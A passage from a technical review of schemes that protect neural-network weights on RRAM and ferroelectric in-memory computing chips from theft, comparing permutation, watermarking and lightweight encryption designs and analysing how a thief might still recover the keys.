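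Huang and colleagues found that they could avoid most of this overhead. With a random key, shuffling just one layer of VGG-8 brought its accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 20%, wherever in the network that layer was. Shuffling an early layer adds the least overhead because it has fewer channels. They did not shuffle the first layer, since a colour image has only three channels and a thief could try all six orders. With 8-bit weights, the designer can also save energy by shuffling only the arrays that hold the two most significant bits, which have the greatest effect on accuracy.

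### Counting the keys

A layer with N channels has N! possible orders, because the first channel can go to any of N rows, the second to any of the remaining N − 1, and so on. Four channels have 24 orders, and 128 channels have about 3.9 × 10²¹⁵.

A thief doesn't need to get every channel right, though. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, accuracy recovered as more of a random key's positions matched the real one, and with 64 of 128 correct the loss was too small to protect the network. They therefore calculated an upper limit on the chance that a random key matches the real one in at least n of N positions:

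[C(N, n) · (N − n)!] / N!

C(N, n) = N! / (n!(N − n)!) is the number of ways to choose which n positions match. The remaining N − n channels can go in any order, which gives the factor (N − n)!. Dividing the product by N!, the total number of keys, leaves 1/n!.

The formula gives an upper bound on the probability because it counts some keys more than once. With four channels and at least two matches, it gives 1/2. The exact probability is 7/24, because seven of the 24 orders have at least two matches. The formula overestimates it by counting the completely correct order six times, once for each pair of positions.

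For N = 128 and n = 64, the limit is 1/64!, or about one in 10⁸⁹. A thief who tried a billion random keys a second would need on the order of 10⁷² years.

The limit does not depend on N, so a wider layer does not make it harder to match a given number of positions. On average, a random key matches in exactly one position whatever the width. Wide layers are safer because a thief needs more matches to get useful accuracy. With 32 channels, half the key is 16 positions, and 16! is about 21 trillion. If half were enough there too, a thief with many processors might be able to try that many keys. So the early layers that need the least overhead to shuffle can also have the keys that are easiest to guess.

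As a remedy, Huang and colleagues add fake rows, which contain weights but always receive an input of zero and so contribute no current. With 16 fake rows added to 32 real ones, the thief has to work out which of 48 positions each real channel belongs in. This raises the number of possibilities from 32! (about 2.6 × 10³⁵) to 48!/16! (about 5.9 × 10⁴⁷), but requires a larger shuffle array.

All these figures assume that a thief guesses complete keys at random and learns nothing from the wrong ones. But accuracy rises as more channels are in the correct position, so a thief who builds on partly correct keys can do much better.

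### Hiding which rows form a pair

Minhui Zou, who led the 2022 review cited earlier, has also worked on several permutation schemes. The earliest, *Security Enhancement for RRAM Computing System through Obfuscating Crossbar Row Connections* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), applies to chips that store the positive and negative halves of their weights in separate crossbars. The maker permutes only the rows of the negative crossbar, and a block of switches between the two crossbars connects each row to its counterpart in the other.

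If columns A and B of the example form such a pair, the real weights are +40 and −60 µS. If the key reorders the negative half, a thief who subtracts row by row gets 50 − 80 = −30 and 20 − 10 = +10 µS. For the usual inputs, the stolen column would output −5 µA instead of 2 µA.

This isn't enough for analog cells, because an attacker may be able to calculate the weights from one crossbar. In one common method, both cells in a pair start at a middle value and move equally far in opposite directions. If the middle is 50 µS, a weight of +40 µS becomes 70 and 30 µS, and anyone who reads the 70 can calculate the weight without finding the other cell. Zou and colleagues therefore give each pair its own random starting value, so the same weight might be 70 and 30 µS in one place and 85 and 45 µS in another. Two-state cells don't need random starting values, because a single "off" cell could belong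 to a weight of −1 or 0.

A switch block that could connect any of 256 rows to any other would be very large. Many chips limit the current by turning on only 16 rows at a time, so the 2020 design connects 16 rows per step. It does this with a mixture of multiplexers, which select one of several inputs, and demultiplexers, which send one input to one of several outputs. This cuts the block to 1.10% of its original area and adds no delay on such a chip. It also cuts the number of possible orders from 256!, about 10⁵⁰⁷, to (16!)¹⁷, about 10²²⁶, which is still far too many to guess.

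To save more area, the designer can protect only some layers and bits. Errors in an early layer spread through all the later ones, and hiding the pairs in the first layer alone brought the accuracy of all three simulated networks below 45%. With the most important layers protected, the stolen copies were less than 20% accurate.

### Moving blocks of weights

Wang, Jin and Li presented a lower-overhead scheme at the chip-design conference ASP-DAC in 2021. It divides a crossbar into blocks of cells that the chip activates together and reorders the blocks along the column direction. A 128 × 128 crossbar that turns on eight rows and eight columns at a time has 16 bands of 16 blocks each. If each band has its own order, there are (16!)¹⁶ arrangements.

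This number shrinks quickly if the chip activates more rows at once. *TDPP* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) considers a 256 × 256 crossbar that activates half its rows and columns together. This leaves two bands of two blocks, which can be arranged in only four ways. The paper estimates that an attacker would need at most 2⁵² guesses for a complete network, and only 2²², about four million, for the image classifier ResNet-18. If the chip activates all its rows and columns at once, there are no separate blocks to rearrange. The research chip NeuRRAM can do this, so progress in chip design could make this defence useless.

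The 2020 scheme has a similar limitation. Its switch block works only if a 256-row crossbar activates exactly 16 rows at a time, according to the TDPP paper.

### Permuting both dimensions

Two-dimensional permutation-based protection (TDPP) reorders both the rows and the columns. Its switches are in the digital circuits that process each layer's results, not next to the crossbars, so it doesn't matter how many rows the chip turns on. In the smaller version, the layers run one after another and a single switching module serves the whole chip. In the larger version, layers run at the same time, each tile has its own module, and each layer has its own key.

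The module is a Benes network, an arrangement of switches that each pass two signals straight through or cross them over. A network for 2ᵇ signals needs 2ᵇ⁻¹(2b − 1) switches, and the key has one bit for each. For 256 signals, the key is 128 × 15 = 1,920 bits long. A designer can roughly halve the hardware by using 16 networks of 16 signals each, but then each row can move only within its own group of 16.

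Zou and colleagues tested how small the groups can be. The table shows the stolen networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the single-module version. Guessing would give 10%.

| Network | Unprotected | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | One group of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 86.58% | 24.77% | 10.45% | 10.00% |
| VGG-16 | 91.21% | 15.94% | 10.02% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.27% | 12.82% | 9.88% | 10.00% |
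| GoogLeNet | 79.88% | 9.99% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

However, a stolen model's low accuracy is poor evidence of security. With groups of two, the stolen VGG-16 is only 16% accurate, but Zou and colleagues estimate that a thief needs only about 2¹³ (8,192) guesses before a correct part of the key visibly improves the result. For ResNet-18 with groups of four, they estimate 2³⁸ guesses, which someone with many processors might manage. The protection is convincing only with larger groups.

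The highest estimates for the single-module version are too high. For three of the networks with groups of 256, Zou and colleagues give 2¹⁷²⁸ guesses, but 256 rows have only 256! orders, which is about 2¹⁶⁸⁴. The figures differ because Zou and colleagues count switch settings, and several settings can produce the same order. A four-signal Benes network, for example, has six switches and so 64 settings, but only 24 orders. The overcount hardly matters for numbers this large, though it matters more for the small groups that a designer might choose to save area.

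A more serious problem is that the single-module version uses one key for the rows and columns of every layer. If the module restored the column order by exactly reversing the permutation, each layer's outputs would leave the crossbar in the same order as the next layer's rows wherever the widths matched. The two permutations would then cancel, and the thief would only need to unscramble the inputs to the first layer and the outputs of the last. This weakness could exist despite the 10% accuracy, because a scrambled first layer can ruin the answers by itself.

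Zou and colleagues instead describe restoring the order by flipping the list end to end, permuting it again and flipping it back. This works in their example, where every column moves one place along, but not in general. If the key swaps the first two of four columns, the procedure returns the columns in the order 2, 1, 4, 3. A designer could choose a column order that suits the procedure, but that order would usually differ from the row order and so prevent the cancellation. Giving each layer its own key, as the larger version does, is simpler.

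The thief can also learn part of the key from small layers, because they leave some rows of the crossbar empty. If a layer uses two rows of a four-row crossbar and the permutation moves them to rows 2 and 4, the thief can see that rows 1 and 3 are empty, so only 2! × 2! = 4 of the 24 possible orders fit. TDPP avoids this by packing the used rows together and keeping a separate secret list of where they belong.

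### Moving bits inside a weight

*WESCO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses permutation to address both faulty cells and theft. It applies to chips that store each 8-bit weight in eight two-state cells in one row. Some cells may be permanently stuck at 0 or 1, which does far more harm in a weight's high bits than in its low bits. The maker can reduce this harm by changing the order in which a row stores its bits.

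Suppose the weight is 18, or 00010010 in binary, and the cell for the second bit is stuck at 1. The chip would then hold 01010010, or 82. If the bits are stored in reverse order, the weight becomes 01001000, whose second bit is already 1, so the fault changes nothing and the chip can recover 18. A thief who doesn't know about the reversal would read 72.

All the weights in a row use the same bit order, and one to three extra bits per row record that order and serve as the key. In simulation, the unprotected VGG-16 fell to chance accuracy, about 10%, when 0.1% of cells were faulty, while the most thorough version of WESCO kept its normal accuracy with up to 0.5% faulty. Reading the weights without the key also gave about 10% accuracy. The extra bits add at most 1.17% to the area, for three bits in a row of 32 eight-bit weights. The chip has to process rows with different bit orders separately,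 but this adds little time if it activates only eight rows at once anyway.

The scheme's two purposes, tolerating faults and protecting the weights, conflict because chips with more faults get less protection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who finds the stuck cells in a row might work out why the maker chose that row's order, so they give rows without faults random orders. But when 1% of cells were faulty, practically every row of 128 weights contained at least one, leaving almost no rows to randomise.

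The newest design of this kind is OmniGuard, from Peking University. RRAM-Info's *Peking University researchers develop OmniGuard* (2026) reports that it shuffles individual bits through small Benes networks, which adds 3% to area and 5% to energy use. OmniGuard also encrypts data travelling between the chip and external memory. The encryption runs inside an RRAM array, and RRAM-Info attributes the design's speedup of 1.33 to 4.38 times to this in-array encryption rather than to the shuffle.

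### Swapping rows in small groups

The Keyed Permutor that Rahman and Burleson proposed in 2025 sits between the inputs and the rows of a crossbar and rearranges the input signals in groups of three, using what they call triplet swaps. They give about 2¹⁰⁹ possible keys for a 128-row array. Dividing the rows into 42 groups of three, each with six possible orders, gives the same number, since 6⁴² is about 2¹⁰⁹. The circuit saves hardware by allowing only a tiny fraction of the roughly 2⁷¹⁶ possible orders of all 128 rows. Random guessing would still fail, but if a thief could check one group at a time, 42 × 6 = 252 trials would be enough.

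In circuit simulations with a 45 nm process, the Permutor increased the number of transistors by 2.34%. For a 256 × 128 array, power rose by 9.8% and delay by 5.5%. The column currents fell by 8.8%, so the designer might have to readjust the ADCs. Rahman and Burleson used made-up weights instead of a trained network because they were studying the circuit's behaviour, so their results do not show how accurate a stolen copy would be.

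*Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) describes an even simpler permutation for networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. It groups the rows or columns into pairs, and one key bit per pair determines whether the two swap places, so a layer with 784 inputs needs 392 bits. Rajendran and colleagues combine the swaps with sign changes, so their results do not show how much protection the swaps give on their own. They also cite S3cure, a 2023 scheme that multiplies each weight matrix by permutation matrices before loading it into the crossbar. The user needs the inverse permutations to run the network, which adds a limited one-time performance overhead.

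The scheme in *Enhancing Security of Memristor Computing System Through Secure Weight Mapping* (2022) often appears in the same comparisons, but it changes how selected columns represent their values without moving the columns.

### Comparing accuracy and cost

| Scheme | What moves | Accuracy without the key | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row connections (Zou and colleagues) | Rows of the negative crossbar | Under 20% | Switch block cut to 1.10% of its original area |
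| DualSecure (Huang and colleagues) | Input channels | Under 20% with one layer shuffled | About 50% more area with every layer of a 2-bit network shuffled |
| Wang, Jin and Li | Blocks of weights | As ineffective for a thief as TDPP's, with every layer protected | 8.5 to about 1,200 times the area of TDPP's single module |
| TDPP (Zou and colleagues) | Rows and columns | About 10% with groups of four or more | Under 0.16% of crossbar area and 0.26% of crossbar power with a single module |
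| WESCO (Zhang and colleagues) | Bits within weights | About 10% | At most 1.17% more area |
| Swaps and sign changes (Rajendran and colleagues) | Rows or columns | 7.7–13.3% | Under 1% more power |
| Keyed Permutor (Rahman and Burleson) | Rows, in threes | Not measured | 2.34% more transistors, 9.8% more power |
| OmniGuard (RRAM-Info) | Bits | Not reported | 3% more area, 5% more energy |

Every accuracy in the table comes from simulation, with MNIST for Rajendran and colleagues and CIFAR-10 for the others.

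The overheads are harder to compare because they are percentages of different baselines. TDPP's figures are relative to the crossbars and leave out the circuit that generates the key. Its advantage over the two older schemes is largest on chips with many tiles, because the older schemes need a switch block for each pair of crossbars, while TDPP's smaller version needs one for the entire chip. With 20 tiles, 8-bit cells and 16 active rows, the 2020 scheme takes up 54.5 times as much area as TDPP. With 100 tiles and 1-bit cells, the ratio is about 560.

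Protecting only part of a network saves area but can leave the network partly usable. In one of the TDPP experiments, an intact LeNet was 76.2% accurate on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 49.5% with 25 of the first layer's 75 rows out of order, 28.0% with 50, and 19.6% with all 75. A partly working network may not be worth selling, but it gives a thief a good starting point for retraining.

### What the thief can still see

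A permutation hides less than encryption because it leaves every value unchanged. When the maker swaps the rows of the small crossbar, column A still holds 50 and 20 µS and column B still holds 10 and 80 µS. With 0.1 V on both rows, the columns deliver 7 and 9 µA whichever order the rows are in. A row permutation therefore preserves each column's set of weights and their total. Permuting the columns too hides which column is which, but weights that started in the same row still share a row.

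The thief can learn from this how large the weights typically are, how many are zero and how precisely the network stores them. If the owner adapted a published network, the thief may also recognise groups of weights that hardly changed, and comparing them with the original could reveal the key. DualSecure moves whole channels, so the pattern inside each small image filter stays intact.

Permutation also leaves the architecture visible. The number of used rows and columns gives the size of each layer, and permuting them doesn't change how long a layer runs or how many ADC conversions it makes, so the power attack that recovered LeNet's layout should work as well as before. Wang, Jin and Li add dummy weights, which Rajendran and colleagues describe as a way to hide the size of the weight matrix. Designers with spare cells could add dummy weights to any of the other schemes.

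Zou and colleagues state in the TDPP paper that permutation does not guarantee absolute security and is meant to make the correct weights harder to extract. This is a reasonable goal against a thief who has only a switched-off chip, but permutation does not prevent replication from an unlocked one.

### Watermark columns

Rahman and Burleson also propose a way to help an owner prove a theft after it has happened. They add two columns to the crossbar that hold a fixed pattern of conductances and take no part in the network's calculations. An owner who finds a suspicious chip can apply known inputs and check whether two of its columns deliver the expected currents.

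In the small example, the owner might add a watermark column with 40 µS in row 1 and 70 µS in row 2. Inputs of 0.2 V and 0.1 V would produce 15 µA, and a thief who copied the whole crossbar would also copy this response. A match on two cells is weak evidence, since many other combinations give the same current. But two columns of 128 two-state cells can hold 2²⁵⁶ patterns, so an accidental match is practically impossible. The owner would also need proof that the pattern existed before the theft, such as a dated copy held by someone independent. Otherwise the thief could add a different watermark and claim to be the original owner.

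The watermark survives only if the thief copies the extra columns. A replication attack does not copy them, because the chip's outputs contain no trace of them. A thief who sells the weights as software could leave the columns out. Even a complete clone is useful as evidence only if the owner can obtain it and measure its column currents.

To make the watermark columns hard to find, Rahman and Burleson suggest spreading them among the ordinary ones, giving them a similar structure and adding dummy activity. They simulated the columns' overhead but did not test whether a thief could find them. A fairly simple test is to remove one column at a time from a working software copy and check whether the answers change, which takes 130 tests for a crossbar with 128 ordinary columns and two watermarks. Removing some ordinary columns may also make no difference, but the thief can safely delete those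 too.

A thief without a working copy could still find the watermark columns by tracing the wiring, because their results go only to the circuit that checks the watermark, while ordinary columns feed the next layer. Dummy activity can disguise this difference in a power trace but not in the circuit layout. The permutation gives the watermark some protection, because a thief who doesn't know the key can't tell from the answers which columns matter.

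## Encoding the weight values so that the crossbar can still compute

Permutation leaves every weight value readable. To hide the values, designers have looked for encodings that are weaker than ordinary encryption but, unlike it, let the memristor crossbar keep computing.

### Why an ordinary cipher does not fit

A crossbar multiplies each input by whatever conductance the cell holds. In the two-row crossbar described earlier, 0.2 V on a 50 µS cell gives 10 µA. If encryption changed that cell to 90 µS, the same input would give 18 µA, and the column would add this wrong current to the others.

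If the weights are encrypted with a standard cipher, the chip cannot correct the column current afterwards. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the usual choice for stored data, scrambles 128 bits at a time, and changing one input bit changes about half of the output bits. A sum over encrypted weights therefore has no usable relation to the real sum. Homomorphic encryption preserves arithmetic, but Cai, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption*, consider it too complex for accelerators with non-volatile memory.

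The chip therefore has to decrypt the weights before it uses them. If it reads them out and multiplies them digitally, it loses the benefit of computing in memory. If it writes them back into the crossbar, each weight takes one read, two data transfers and one write, by Cai and colleagues' count. At their figure of 100.6 nanoseconds per RRAM write, restoring VGG-16's roughly 138 million weights one at a time would take about 14 seconds.

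Writing many cells at once would shorten the delay but not reduce the wear. Cai and colleagues put the endurance of many non-volatile memories at a million to ten billion writes. A device that woke once a minute, decrypted its network and encrypted it again would reach a million writes in less than a year. A thief could also cut the power while the chip was working, which would leave the decrypted weights in the cells.

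Faster encryption doesn't solve this. *AIM* runs AES inside non-volatile main memory and encrypts all or part of it only when necessary, but a crossbar would still need the real weights in its cells while it computed. This is much less of a problem for an SRAM chip, which can decrypt its weights as it loads them. *Digital In-Memory Compute for Machine Learning Applications with Input and Model Security* (Kochar and Ashok, 2025) proposes this kind of local decryption with a lightweight cipher.

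### Encrypting only the most important weights

Cai and colleagues accept that the chip must decrypt weights before using them, but reduce the number to a few dozen per layer. Their method, sparse fast gradient encryption, borrows from adversarial examples. It calculates the gradient for each weight, which shows how much a small change in that weight would increase the network's errors. In each layer, it picks the weights with the largest gradients and shifts each by a fixed amount ε in the harmful direction:

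w′ = w + ε · sign(gradient)

With ε = 0.2, a weight of 0.05 with a positive gradient becomes 0.25. To decrypt it, the chip subtracts 0.2. The key lists the changed weights, with one extra bit for the direction of each change. VGG-16 needs at most 30 changes in each of its 16 layers, so its key is about two kilobytes.

The chip decrypts each layer just before using it and encrypts it again afterwards, so at most one layer is exposed at a time if the layers run in turn. The chip can start computing once it has decrypted the first layer. For ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, Cai and colleagues calculate that this delays the start by about 1 µs with RRAM and 4 µs with phase-change memory.

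However, the repeated writes always hit the same cells. A chip that classified one image a second would write to each of them 172,800 times a day. Cells that survive a million writes would last less than six days, while cells that survive ten billion would last about 158 years. Cai and colleagues suggest using the scheme in devices that work only occasionally, such as a phone's face-recognition module, or moving the data between cells to spread the wear.

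They tested the method in simulation on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last two columns of the table show the working network's accuracy on adversarial images that an attacker designed using either the real weights or the partly encrypted ones.

| Network | Normal accuracy | Accuracy of the encrypted copy | Under attack, real weights known | Under attack, encrypted weights known |
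|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.75% | 0.70% | 10.47% | 46.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 0.44% | 21.27% | 58.74% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.38% | 0.14% | 24.39% | 60.49% |
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 0.82% | 11.66% | 37.59% |

The encrypted copy is useless as a classifier, but an attacker can still use it to make the original misclassify inputs, because nearly all the weights are unchanged and readable. With VGG-16, this attack cuts the original's accuracy almost in half.

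Those readable weights also give a thief a good starting point for repairing the network. Cai and colleagues tested whether a thief could find the altered weights by recalculating the gradients on the encrypted copy. In the ResNets, the 1,000 weights with the largest gradients in each layer included only 9–14% of the altered weights on average, but in VGG-16 they included 41%. They point out that choosing 20 weights from 1,000 gives about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ combinations. That figure applies only if the thief needs all 20 at once, and finding some of them may restore part of the accuracy.

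The altered weights may be easier to find by their values. In the ResNet-18 layer that Cai and colleagues examined, the standard deviation is 0.034, so a shift of 0.2 moves a typical weight almost six standard deviations from the mean. Cai and colleagues argue that the changes are hard to detect because the mean and variance of a layer's weights barely move, but 20 changes among more than 100,000 weights would hardly affect an average even if each change were large. A thief could set the largest weights in each layer to zero. This would need no labelled images, but it might not work because some of those weights would be genuine and important. The shift in the deeper ResNets is 0.1, which is harder to spot.

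### Flipping a few bits in a spiking network

Gradients are a poor guide to the important weights in a spiking network, because its neurons either fire or don't, so a small change in a weight often has no effect. *SNNGX* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead searches for these weights with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by selection, recombination and random change.

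The algorithm considers only the most significant bit of each weight in one layer, which holds the sign. It starts with 100 candidates, in which nearly all of these bits are flipped. It tests each candidate on a few labelled examples and scores it higher for lower accuracy and fewer flipped bits. It keeps the best 60% and creates new candidates by combining the choices of two survivors. Random mutation then restores about 5% of the flipped bits to their original values. In a layer with 5,120 weights, this would reduce the number of flips to 50 after about 90 generations, while selection keeps the most damaging combinations.

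For NMNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits for spiking networks, flipping 30 to 50 bits was enough to ruin the accuracy. The gradient method had little effect even when it flipped 50 bits. The table shows the result with the fewest flipped bits for each of the five tasks.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the key | Random guessing | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST (digits) | 98.1% | 19.7% | 10% | 37 |
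| DVSGesture (hand gestures) | 91.7% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17 |
| EEGMMIDB (brain signals) | 86.2% | 48.9% | 50% | 77 |
| Braille letters (touch) | 99.0% | 26.4% | 3.6% | 10 |
| SHD (speech) | 65.6% | 19.6% | 5% | 230 |

Wong and colleagues describe these results as close to random guessing. That is true for the gestures and brain signals, but the Braille network is still seven times as accurate as guessing. The owner needs about one labelled example per class. When the team left two or three classes out of the search, the encrypted network still recognised about that many classes normally.

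The chip never writes the real bits back into its cells. It multiplies first and decrypts the product, using XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ. If x is an input bit and wᴱ is the flipped weight bit, then:

x · (wᴱ XOR 1) = (x · wᴱ) XOR x

Suppose the real weight bit is 1, so the cell holds 0. With an input of 1, the cell produces 0, and 0 XOR 1 gives the correct product, 1. With an input of 0, the cell also produces 0, and 0 XOR 0 gives the correct product, 0.

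This works for one cell at a time but not for a whole column, because once the column has added the currents, the circuit can no longer correct only the cells with flipped bits. SNNGX therefore senses each product separately and adds the results with digital adders. This avoids the rewriting and the ADCs but loses the analog addition that makes an ordinary crossbar efficient.

In circuit simulations, the decryption module took up 4.7% of the area and limited the chip to 25 MHz. Wong and colleagues report that it uses 59 to 6,780 times less energy than a scheme that rewrites encrypted cells, but that scheme chooses bits at random and has to encrypt more of them, about 820,000 instead of 37 for NMNIST. The module uses more energy per bit, 14.75 picojoules compared with about 1 for rewriting a cell, so the whole saving comes from selecting bits carefully so that fewer need encrypting.

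Choosing so few bits makes the key easier to recover. In the gesture network, restoring 5 of the 17 flipped bits brought the accuracy back to 40%. Wong and colleagues estimate that trying every set of up to five bits among the layer's 1,152 weights would take 27 years on one high-end graphics card, or about ten days on 1,000 cards. They recommend encrypting at least 30 weights in a layer, but the gesture and Braille results in the table were obtained with fewer.

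They also assume that the thief has no training samples and cannot retrain the network, citing European data protection law and trade secrecy. This is a strong assumption, because the owner needed only eight labelled examples to find the flips for NMNIST. A thief with about as many examples, or with a working chip to supply the labels, could try a genetic search for flips that raise the accuracy.

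### Changing the signs of weights and inputs together

Binary networks allow an encoding that covers every weight and needs no decryption, because it preserves the arithmetic that a standard cipher destroys. Rajendran and colleagues combine the pairwise swaps described earlier with sign changes. If W is the weight matrix, the chip stores

W* = PDW

where P is the permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of +1s and −1s chosen by the key. Each −1 in D reverses the signs of one row of weights. The chip treats its inputs in the same way, so x becomes PDx.

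For example, a column with the weights +1, −1 and +1 and the inputs +1, +1 and −1 should give the sum 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Suppose the key reverses the sign of the weight in the first row and then swaps the second and third rows.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | +1 | −1 | +1 | |
| Original inputs | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stored weights | −1 | +1 | −1 | |
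| Transformed inputs | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

A thief who applies the original inputs to the stored weights gets −1 + 1 + 1 = +1, so the neuron gives the opposite answer. With the key, the sum survives in a matrix of any size:

(PDW)ᵀ(PDx) = WᵀDPᵀPDx = WᵀD²x = Wᵀx

PᵀP cancels as it did for permutation alone, and D² cancels because reversing a sign twice restores it.

Each weight occupies two cells, one with low resistance and one with high, and their order gives the weight's sign. An input of +1 drives one of the two rows and −1 drives the other. This keeps the circuit simple, because reversing an input only requires driving the other row.

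Rajendran and colleagues can also reverse whole columns, which changes the sign of each column's sum. The chip then flips the output back. The neuron's threshold also changes sign, but it needs a small correction for ties, because a difference of 0 between the sum and the threshold counts as +1. If both are 4, the correct output is +1. After the reversal both are −4, so the difference is still 0, and the chip would wrongly flip the resulting +1 to −1. The scheme therefore adds 2 to the reversed threshold, which makes the difference −2. The neuron then gives −1, which the chip correctly flips to +1. Adding 2 doesn't affect the other cases, because the sums and thresholds in this scheme are always even.

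The same principle works for weights that can take more than two values. Rajendran and colleagues note that the 2022 secure weight mapping scheme uses the ones' complement, which flips every bit of a number. An analog equivalent would replace each conductance G in a column with 100 µS − G. Column B of the small crossbar would then hold 90 and 20 µS instead of 10 and 80 µS, and would output 20 µA for the usual inputs of 0.2 V and 0.1 V. The chip would subtract this from 30 µA, which is 100 µS times the summed inputs of 0.3 V, to get the correct 10 µA.

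These encodings add little overhead because one key bit covers many weights, but this leaves patterns in the stored data. The first layer of Rajendran and colleagues' network has 784 inputs and 512 outputs, so 784 sign bits cover 401,408 weights. If two weights in the same row have the same sign, their signs still match after the whole row's signs are flipped or the row is moved. A thief can therefore count exactly how many inputs have weights of the same sign in any two columns. A thief who learns the real weights of one column can work out much of the key for all the others.

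Rajendran and colleagues call their method a very special case of fully homomorphic encryption, because the chip computes without decrypting the weights. Their theorem proves that the network's outputs stay correct, but not that the weights stay secret.

### Building weights from shared cells

*SRA*, by Zhao, Zhang and Yang, changes how the crossbar represents numbers so that no single line of cells holds a weight. It uses stochastic computing, which represents a value between 0 and 1 by the share of ones in a stream of bits. To multiply two values, a circuit outputs a 1 wherever both streams have a 1. For example, 01101010 represents 4/8 and 00010010 represents 2/8. Both have a 1 only in the seventh position, so the result is 1/8, the correct product. In general the result is approximate, because it depends on where the ones fall.

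This suits a crossbar with two-state cells, since each cell can compare one pair of bits and the total current indicates how many pairs match. Zhao and colleagues divide each line of cells into segments of four. The chip builds a weight from segments of two neighbouring lines, using one secret bit per segment position to choose the line.

In a small version with four segments per line, suppose the segments of the first line contain 3, 0, 2 and 1 ones, and those of the second contain 1, 4, 0 and 2. If the key selects the first line, the second, the second and the first, the weight is (3 + 4 + 0 + 1)/16 = 8/16. The unused segments form another weight, 5/16. A thief who reads straight along each line gets 6/16 and 7/16.

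The real design has 64 segments per line because an 8-bit weight needs a stream of 256 bits. Storing one weight per stream would take 32 times as much space as ordinary binary. Zhao and colleagues reduce this to four times by using eight 64-bit keys on the same cells, so that each pair of lines holds 16 overlapping weights. An optimisation program chooses the number of ones in each segment to match all 16 weights as closely as possible, and further training compensates for the errors. ResNet-50 could use eight keys within their limit of a 1% loss in accuracy, and a smaller network for CIFAR-10 could use 14.

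In simulation, the design was 1.14 times as fast as ISAAC, a well-known unprotected RRAM accelerator, and used 9% less energy. These gains come largely from a cell layout that switches off half the array at a time and blocks stray currents. The encoding does not save energy.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that a thief would need 2⁶⁷ guesses to find the eight keys. They found that a single wrong key bit noticeably reduced the accuracy of every network, and more wrong bits reduced it further. As with permutation keys, a thief who already has most of a key could therefore correct the rest by checking which changes raise the accuracy.

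The chip also converts each layer's inputs into bit streams with a secret pattern. In *SRA*, a pirate device with a different pattern reaches 15% accuracy on MNIST, 39% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A companion paper by Zhao, Zhang and Yang, *A DNN Protection Solution for PIM accelerators with Model Compression*, reports the same figures for a pirate device without the segment keys, so it is unclear which secret provides the protection. In *SRA*, using the weights as ordinary binary numbers gave 78% accuracy on MNIST and 62% on SVHN. On SVHN, where the protected chip is 95% accurate, a thief would have a partly working network in either case.

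The weights' signs are stored in a separate crossbar, which a thief may be able to read. Zhao and colleagues argue that the signs alone do not produce useful results. A thief who wanted to retrain the network would still get one correct bit of every weight from the signs.

The companion paper reduces storage further by letting similar crossbars share one set of cells. The chip records which rows and columns to flip to approximate each original crossbar. The approximation reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 71.6%, and recalibrating the network raised it to 74.5%.

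### Undoing an XOR while reading the cell

Ferroelectric memories can decrypt a bit while reading it. Each cell is a transistor that stores a bit as its threshold voltage, the voltage needed to switch it on. At a read voltage between the two possible thresholds, only a low-threshold transistor conducts.

In *Embedding security into ferroelectric FET array via in situ memory operation*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) XOR each bit with a key bit and store the encrypted result in a pair of transistors with opposite states. The upper transistor has the low threshold if the encrypted bit is 0, and the lower one has it if the encrypted bit is 1. To read the pair, the chip applies the read voltage to the upper transistor if the key bit is 1 and to the lower one if the key bit is 0.

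If the real bit and the key bit are both 1, the encrypted bit is 0, so the upper transistor has the low threshold. The correct key applies the voltage to that transistor, so current flows and the chip reads 1. The wrong key applies it to the lower transistor, so no current flows and the chip reads 0.

Xu and colleagues tested this on a fabricated 8 × 7 array that held 28 encrypted bits. The correct keys recovered all of them, while a key of all zeros recovered half and a random key recovered 32.1%. The team treats the lowest figure as the best protection, but the ideal for single bits is 50%, because a thief who knew that only 32% were right could flip every bit and get 68% right. With only 28 bits, the gap between 32.1% and 50% may well be due to chance.

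The basic scheme uses one key bit for a whole block of memory. The block contains either the real data or its inverse, so a thief has only two versions to try. The chip can give each cell its own key bit, but reading each row then takes two cycles because the cells in a row share their gate wires. If the owner encrypts everything, the paired cells also double the area of the core array.

*In-Situ Encryption of Single-Transistor Nonvolatile Memories without Density Loss* (Ovy, Duan and colleagues, 2025) removes both drawbacks by using the direction of the current as the key. For a key bit of 1, the chip puts a high voltage on one side of the transistor and starts the other side, where it reads the output, at zero. For a key bit of 0, it swaps the two voltages. A conducting transistor pulls the output to the opposite side's voltage, which equals the key bit. A transistor that is off leaves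 the output at its starting value, the inverse of the key bit. The output is therefore the stored bit XOR the key bit.

The method recovered every bit correctly on a fabricated array of 48 cells. When each cell stored two bits, 3 of the 48 cells gave wrong results. Ovy and colleagues attribute these errors to a narrow range of thresholds and to writing without a verification step, and they expect better devices to fix them. Two-bit cells also need three read cycles.

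Both teams compared their designs with AES hardware at 25 MHz, partly by calculation.

| | AES engine | Transistor pair | Single transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (megabits per second) | 28 | 640 | 1,280 |
| Decryption (megabits per second) | 28 | 200, or 400 if a row shares one key bit | 400 |
| Transistors per encrypted bit | 1, plus the engine | 2 | 1 |

At these rates, decrypting VGG-16 with 8-bit weights would take 39 seconds with AES and about 3 seconds with the single-transistor design.

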